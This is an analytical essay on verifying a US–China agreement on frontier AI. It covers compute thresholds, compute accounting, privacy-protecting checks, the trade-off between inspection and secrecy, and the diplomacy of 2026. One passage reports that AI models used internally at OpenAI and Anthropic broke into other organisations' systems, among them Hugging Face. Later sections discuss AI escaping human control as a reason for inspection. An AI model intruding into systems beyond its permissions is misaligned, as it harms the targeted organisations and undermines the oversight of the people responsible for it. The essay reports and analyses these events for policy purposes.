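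The article compares this with the American and Russian inspectors who counted nuclear warheads by hand. But under New START the host could cover its warheads, and the Americans at Votkinsk stayed outside the plant. An inspector who reads an AI company's code and messages is more like one who sits in the missile designers' office. No arms control treaty between great powers has allowed comparable access.

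### A US–China rule on large training runs

Daley considers an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and let the other side monitor it. The agreement would warn each country of what the other was doing without capping either country's training. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two governments have proposed a much less intrusive system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

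How intrusive the monitoring has to be depends heavily on the threshold. In 2024, Belfield described 10²⁶ arithmetic operations as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's top speed, 100,000 chips would reach that threshold in 29 days. Satellites would probably notice a site that large. If the threshold were 10²⁴ operations, 1,000 chips could reach it in the same time, and satellites would probably miss the building that housed them.

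The strictest of the eight proposals, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute, so the threshold would have to fall over time to catch the same capabilities, and monitoring would have to extend to smaller and smaller sites.

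To enforce Daley's rule, inspectors would need to establish four things, and each would bring them close to something secret.

| What inspectors must establish | What they might also learn |
|---|---|
| **How many chips there are, and where** | Which sites an enemy would want to attack, and how much compute the state could mobilise |
| **How the chips are connected and how busy they are** | Bottlenecks, breakdowns and the pace of a company's experiments |
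| **Whether a declared run matches its description** | Training data, code, methods and the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model |
| **That the other chips are not training a large model** | Military and intelligence work, and the private data of customers |

The last requirement causes the most trouble. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which a data centre's operator shows what its chips have been doing to demonstrate that too little chip time is left over for a forbidden run. A country with two million chips of the speed assumed above would have about 8.6 billion chip-hours in six months. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 69 million of them, or 0.8%, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the country's chip time to rule one out.

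If the agreement exempted 1% of the chips for secret government work, those chips could complete an undeclared run within the six months. Raising the threshold tenfold would leave room for an exemption of up to 8%, but would also allow much larger undeclared runs. These figures are invented, and they rest on one of Harack and colleagues' pessimistic assumptions, that chips in different places can work together efficiently. They still show why it would be hard for an AI agreement to exempt the army and the intelligence agencies, even though most arms control agreements have left unrelated military work alone.

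### How much privacy-protecting methods could help

Harack and colleagues deliberately chose assumptions that make verification hard: developers can spread training across many small data centres with little loss, algorithms may improve rapidly, armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and a treaty may have to cover even that work. On these assumptions, they judged that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules on computing in data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Verifying compliance with rules on AI in weapons would still be difficult.

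Vaynman and Volpe put military AI among the technologies for which agreements usually fail. Harack and colleagues partly disagree, objecting that earlier work of this kind did not examine methods that check a computation without revealing its contents. Writers in both the United States and China are also hopeful about these methods. Lawfare, an American website on national security law, has argued that they would let the two countries verify a treaty without giving up their secrets. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data.

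Dong is right in principle, but Harack and colleagues found in 2025 that the purest form of such proofs needed far too much computing to use at scale. The alternative is to process the data on protected chips, but a government that has the chips in its own building may be able to defeat their protection. Human experts might settle some of the disputes that software cannot, but Harack and colleagues observe that an expert's memory can't be wiped like a computer's. They consider having assessors work in a sealed building, send out only yes-or-no verdicts, and in extreme cases live cut off from the world for years afterwards. They admit that such isolation would be unworkable in most situations.

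*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers that the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, falls between these positions. The researchers treat verification based on oversight, on proofs and on infrastructure as complementary. They say the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and contact with the authorities. It is encouraging that researchers from both sides could agree on this much, but they were not negotiating for their governments.

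Privacy-protecting methods could plausibly make commercial secrets a minor obstacle to monitoring a rule on the size of training runs. Inspectors would need to know only how much computing a company used, and a device could in principle report that without revealing the content of the computation. Chemical inspectors had a similar advantage.

Rules on research are more like the biological case, where the evidence is often the secret itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers using software to scan everything users type and models answer, and reviewing companies' training data, to detect forbidden research. An automated check might report only violations, but somebody would have to decide what counted as one, and resolving a disputed case would probably require showing the research to people.

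The methods help least with undeclared chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that its checks would cover only monitored chips, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* leaves out undeclared compute. A cryptographic proof can show what a known chip did, but not that a closed building contains no chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to be the first part of an agreement to fail as thresholds fall. Six of the eight proposals they compared include challenge inspections, which would bring back the old problem of foreign inspectors asking to enter a military base.

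### Physical access in place of technology

Scher and Thiergart agree that most of the ideal technical solutions are not ready, but argue that governments with enough political will can often use greater access instead, such as inspectors and cameras in data centres. They are probably right about detection. In terms of the transparency–security trade-off, though, a government that makes up for missing technology this way has to expose more, which is what governments have most often refused to do.

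They assume the political will this would require, which they compare to a worldwide version of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Baker and colleagues also cite those attacks, along with the Cuban missile crisis, as evidence that a severe threat can make rivals cooperate deeply and quickly. Neither event supports the idea that fear makes a country admit foreign inspectors. The Soviet Union refused all test inspections nine months after the missile crisis, and the United States still rejected inspections for biological weapons after the anthrax letters of 2001. Governments did cooperate more after both scares, but without admitting inspectors from rival countries.

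AI Frontiers offers a reason why giving inspectors access might compromise secrecy less for AI than for other technologies. Employees move between companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards, and foreign governments can bribe insiders or break into networks. If a rival can already get a company's secrets, inspections would reveal little more to it.

The reasoning is sound but incomplete. An inspection does harm only by exposing more than ordinary spying would. Harack and colleagues make the same point, but they also warn that governments should not expect intelligence to be reliable or mutual. A spy may obtain one document and miss the next, whereas inspectors with permanent access to a company's records would see nearly everything as it happened. Delaying a rival's discoveries also matters. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security*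 (2025) accepts that Chinese researchers will probably discover most American technical secrets eventually, but argues that a lead of even a few months could be an important advantage, especially if AI progress speeds up.

The argument also applies mainly to companies' secrets. A rival that has learned from an AI company's leaks may still not know which intelligence agency rents the company's chips or what the agency does with them. If AI companies improve their security, as many people urge, granting access would reveal more that rivals don't already know.

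### When better tools make inspection more revealing

Daley objects that AI improves both monitoring and spying. The software that detects a forbidden training run can also draw conclusions from records that look harmless. Repeated reports on how busy a data centre's chips are might reveal how often a company runs experiments. Combined with satellite pictures, job advertisements and electricity use, they might show when the next model is due. The host also has to worry about what future tools could extract from records the inspectors already hold.

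This can set off a feedback loop. A host government that fears such inferences gives inspectors less data, which leaves them less certain that it is complying. Better analysis recovers some of that certainty but makes it harder for the host to know what else the data reveal, so it assumes the worst. The other side asks for more access to remove its doubts. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then call the remaining uncertainty unacceptable, much as opponents of the test ban did, and demand inspections that the host finds even more threatening.

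The X-ray machine at Votkinsk partly supports both Daley and the optimists, because it made inspection less revealing but Soviet officials still objected to the stored images. Better tools would therefore help an AI agreement only if they improve detection faster than they increase exposure. Daley explains how exposure could grow faster but measures neither effect, so the loop is a serious risk rather than a prediction.

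Daley's proposed remedy is filterability, his term for a monitoring system that separates the answer about compliance from all other information and lets the host check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but says nobody knows whether a whole monitoring system could limit leakage against a hostile state. He recommends joint testing before negotiations begin. Scientists spent two decades on such work for the nuclear test ban, a pace that would be far too slow for AI.

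### If a few months' lead could be decisive

A government that thinks it is about to win would object even to monitoring that kept its methods completely private. If the leading country believed that a few more months would give it the lasting advantage Daley describes, monitoring would hurt it by warning its rival.

Coe and Vaynman's result that harmless monitoring always makes a deal possible may not help here, because AI might not leave the other side time to react. Daley points out that if inspectors discover a forbidden training run only after the company has trained and copied the model, they have provided information but no warning. Governments that feared a decisive lead would therefore want monitoring during the run, with a quick way to challenge anything suspicious. This kind of monitoring is the hardest to keep private, because information about a model is most useful to a rival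 while the model is still being trained.

Fear of losing control of AI could change the leading country's calculation. A government that expected its own next model to be uncontrollable would have less reason to protect its lead and more reason to want its rival monitored. It would have to fear this from its own laboratories as well as the rival's, because a government that trusted its own engineers and feared only the rival's would have good reason to demand inspections abroad and refuse them at home.

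## What governments have accepted on AI as alarm has grown

American and Chinese officials spent much of 2026 talking about the dangers of AI, but by early December neither government had agreed to let the other's inspectors into a data centre or laboratory. Over the same period, the companies building AI and the public became openly worried about it.

### Who is alarmed

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies, disclosed that models they were using internally had broken into other organisations' computer systems. One of OpenAI's targets was Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Both companies paused training on new models and largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington.

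That month more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were worried about AI systems that speed up their own improvement by doing AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter, which did not specify how governments should slow the work down.

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. By 2026, experts could point to real incidents, and company employees were asking for international action. In an October 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a research centre part-run by the Associated Press, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. This is a loose measure of fear that AI is dangerous, since respondents may be worried about their jobs, and it does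 not show whether they would accept Chinese inspectors in California.

The two presidents, who would have to approve any inspections, have sounded calmer. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). In a speech in China, Xi called for taking the risks seriously and keeping AI "always under human control". He may have meant something different by this than American researchers would, because Chinese officials and scholars define loss of control in many ways.

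American officials' actions suggest more concern than Trump's speeches do. The administration generally opposes regulation, but in June it set up a system for testing powerful models before release. It also used export controls to keep two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, off the market for weeks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes one of these controls, an order barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 because hostile governments or criminals might get around its safeguards.

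### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The early international statements on AI contained warnings and promises but no provisions for monitoring. In November 2023 the United States, China and 26 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which they recognised that AI could do catastrophic harm. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed the closing declaration but the United States and Britain did not.

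American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American administration. Trump and Xi then discussed AI at three meetings in 2026, and the two governments described the results differently.

| | American account | Chinese account |
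|---|---|---|
| **May, Beijing** | No matching announcement of AI talks by the middle of the year | The two governments will hold a dialogue on AI |
| **September, Washington** | A regular dialogue on "risks and benefits", and a channel for reporting incidents | The two sides can continue their dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of AI |
| **November, Shenzhen** | Humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI | The two sides should guard against security risks and keep AI under human control |

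The Chinese foreign ministry announced the May agreement in two sentences, reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments' accounts differed on more than AI. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) finds that Washington presented the whole summit as a set of deals, while Beijing presented it as agreement on a doctrine.

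The September agreement between the US and China to set up an AI incident channel went furthest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on the channel at talks with Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. China Daily's report on those talks, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), contained a single sentence on AI. The White House announced the channel after Xi's visit that week but did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's account of the summit stressed preventing misuse (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

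The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Two months later, Chinese state media used that term when reporting Trump's remarks but still used "artificial intelligence" when reporting Xi's.

An incident channel is a weak form of declaration, because each government decides what to report and the other has no right to check. It could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, such as the Chinese government mistaking an American model's attack on a Chinese power company for a deliberate act by the United States.

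Before the November meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards, he said Trump and Xi had agreed not to launch any major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account mentions human control of AI but no military agreement (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026), though it is a short summary, so the omission may mean little. In any case, an outsider would find it very hard to check whether a human had approved an attack.

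Neither government announced an AI commitment in 2026 that includes inspection. Chinese state television came closest to requesting it around the start of September, when it set out conditions for that month's talks. It wanted the two sides to separate real security threats from technological competition. It also asked whether the United States should first investigate companies such as Anthropic and "subject them to third-party audits".

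The Center for American Progress argues that the United States has mostly met this second condition, because Illinois will soon require audits. But an auditor under Illinois law would not report to Beijing. The broadcaster also did not offer similar audits of Chinese companies, so its post shows what China might demand but not what it would accept. Its suggestion of "joint testing and possible regulation" of dangerous capabilities is more promising, because joint tests would require both countries to reveal something. Washington had proposed only that AI companies in both countries "police themselves" and share information about cyberattacks.

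### How governments monitor AI companies at home

Governments have accepted much more monitoring of AI companies by their own officials and auditors than by a rival state.

| | What officials or auditors can do | From |
|---|---|---|
| **China** | Require security assessments of many public AI services | 2023 |
| **California** | Receive reports of serious safety incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
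| **US federal government** | Test models for up to 30 days before release, if the developer agrees | June 2026 |
| **European Union** | Evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale | August 2026 |
| **New York** | Receive reports of serious safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| **Illinois** | Require a yearly independent audit of large developers | 2028 |

The American federal tests focus on hacking. The government keeps its benchmark secret because publishing the threshold for a dangerous model could reveal what American agencies can do in cyberspace. Asia Society stresses that developers take part voluntarily, but the Center for American Progress calls the arrangement a secret licensing system in practice and points out that OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of its GPT-5.6 model. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency has gone further with Anthropic,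 testing its models in a Top Secret setting since April 2024 to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

These tests show why governments accept domestic monitoring more easily than foreign inspection. An American official who learns how a model finds security flaws can pass the information to American agencies. A Chinese inspector who watched the same test might learn how to carry out the attack and which attacks the Americans worry about.

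The information that the state laws require is less secret. New York and California require large developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois audits will be the first that any American state requires, Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The alarm of mid-2026 explains little of this monitoring. California and New York passed their laws in 2025, and the European Union set the August 2026 date in a 2024 law. Even the federal testing order came a month before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents. The order is still the best evidence here that danger makes monitoring more acceptable, because an administration that disliked regulation adopted it out of concern about hacking. But the additional inspectors were American, as they were after the 2001 anthrax letters.

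Europe is a partial exception to the domestic pattern, because its rules also cover foreign companies. The European Commission can evaluate American models sold in Europe and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested American models before release since 2024, with the companies' consent.

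Foreign officials can therefore gain some access to American AI. But the Commission has power because it controls a large market, much as the chemical weapons treaty used trade to attract members. Europe and Britain are also American allies, so their access is weak evidence of whether Washington would admit Chinese officials. The US government has not welcomed international oversight. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

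### Why fear has not opened laboratories to rivals

Both governments have good reason to fear misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists. In August, Bessent's reported agenda for the talks included keeping powerful models away from such groups, and in September Xi spoke of preventing misuse together. This shared interest creates little need for mutual inspection, because each government can reduce the danger by controlling what its own companies release and can use an incident channel to warn the other when something goes wrong.

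The risk of an AI system escaping human control is a stronger reason for inspection, because such a system could come from either country's laboratories. However, each government seems to worry more about the other's laboratories, which gives it no reason to open its own. The Center for American Progress thinks that Chinese leaders trust their control over Chinese companies and mostly fear that an American company will rush out a model to please investors. This is a guess about private beliefs, but it fits the state broadcaster's demand for audits. Bessent said in November that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

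The American belief in the value of a lead also works against any agreement to slow down. On 8 September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Taken literally, this supports verification, since inspectors could show whether China had paused, but Washington has not drawn that conclusion. In Shenzhen, Trump again warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

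China's official position is more favourable to international rules, but China also gains more from them. It is behind in advanced chips, so rules that slowed the leader would help it catch up. Asia Times (2026) reports that some Chinese commentators say Washington asked for talks because it fears losing the race. If Chinese leaders believe this, they may treat an American request for inspections as an attempt to hold China back.

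US chip controls give China some reason not to provide an accurate register of its chips, which would show US officials how well the controls were working and which sources of chips to cut off next. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Khrushchev had a similar reason to resist inspections, which would have revealed how few long-range missiles the Soviet Union had.

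Whole-lab inspection would put American secrets at risk too. In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the codes that protect communications and payments. Their models had found weaknesses in some of these codes. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings. A Chinese inspector with full access to the labs could have learned of the weaknesses before anyone repaired them.

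Another reason for the lack of progress, according to Asia Society, is that neither government has an institution able to carry out an agreement. The American centre with the most experience of testing models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, cannot block a release. In April the White House removed the centre's new director after four days, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing evaluations. In China, responsibility for AI is spread among many ministries and agencies.

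This probably helps explain why the talks are slow, but it explains less well why no government has offered access. The Pentagon created its missile inspectorate only after the 1987 treaty, and had it working within seven months. Recruiting AI inspectors might take longer, because most people with the necessary skills work for the companies they would inspect. Even so, governments have usually decided to admit inspectors before building an inspectorate.

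### Would a disaster change this?

Some supporters of an AI treaty accept that governments are not ready for intrusive monitoring but expect a disaster to change their minds. The incidents of July 2026 were a small test of that expectation. The Center for American Progress believes they helped bring the American and Chinese governments together. The incidents cannot have started the process, because Trump and Xi had agreed in May to hold talks, but they may have influenced the incident channel that American officials proposed in September.

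That would match what happened after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Within five months, governments had negotiated a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. The Soviet Union signed it, but it gave nobody the right to inspect a reactor.

A much larger AI disaster might have a greater effect, but that would depend on whom governments blamed. If a terrorist used a freely available model to make a virus, governments would probably restrict such models and tighten controls at home. If a Chinese model shut down American hospitals, many Americans would suspect an attack, and governments rarely admit inspectors from a country they think is attacking them. Governments would be most likely to accept inspection if a company lost control of its own model, the damage reached both countries, and each government concluded that its own laboratories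 could cause the next disaster.

Asia Society doubts that any single event will focus attention as the first atomic test did in 1945, because private companies develop AI through many small releases. This may be too confident, since a sudden catastrophe is possible even if progress is gradual. But the July incidents show that people can draw different lessons from the same event. AI company employees called for a slower pace, while two months later Bessent ruled out a pause.

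A fair test of the forecast needs a threshold fixed in advance. A reasonable one is an event caused by AI that kills at least a hundred people, or cuts off a large country's electricity or payments for several days. The forecast would then gain strong support if, within two years:

- the United States and China both admitted foreign or international inspectors to AI sites that had been closed to them;
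- the inspectors actually carried out visits;
- records or testimony showed that fear of another disaster had persuaded leaders to agree.

Access that one country granted under sanctions or in exchange for chips would be weaker evidence for the forecast. More safety statements, hotlines or domestic audits would not confirm it, because governments have already accepted all of these without a disaster. If a disaster passed the threshold and both governments were still keeping inspectors out two years later, that would be good evidence against the forecast.

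The Hugging Face attack could already serve as a smaller test of whether Washington will reveal anything about a failure in an American laboratory. The Center for American Progress recommended that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on the attack and answer their questions. Letting Chinese experts examine some of the technical records would go further. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
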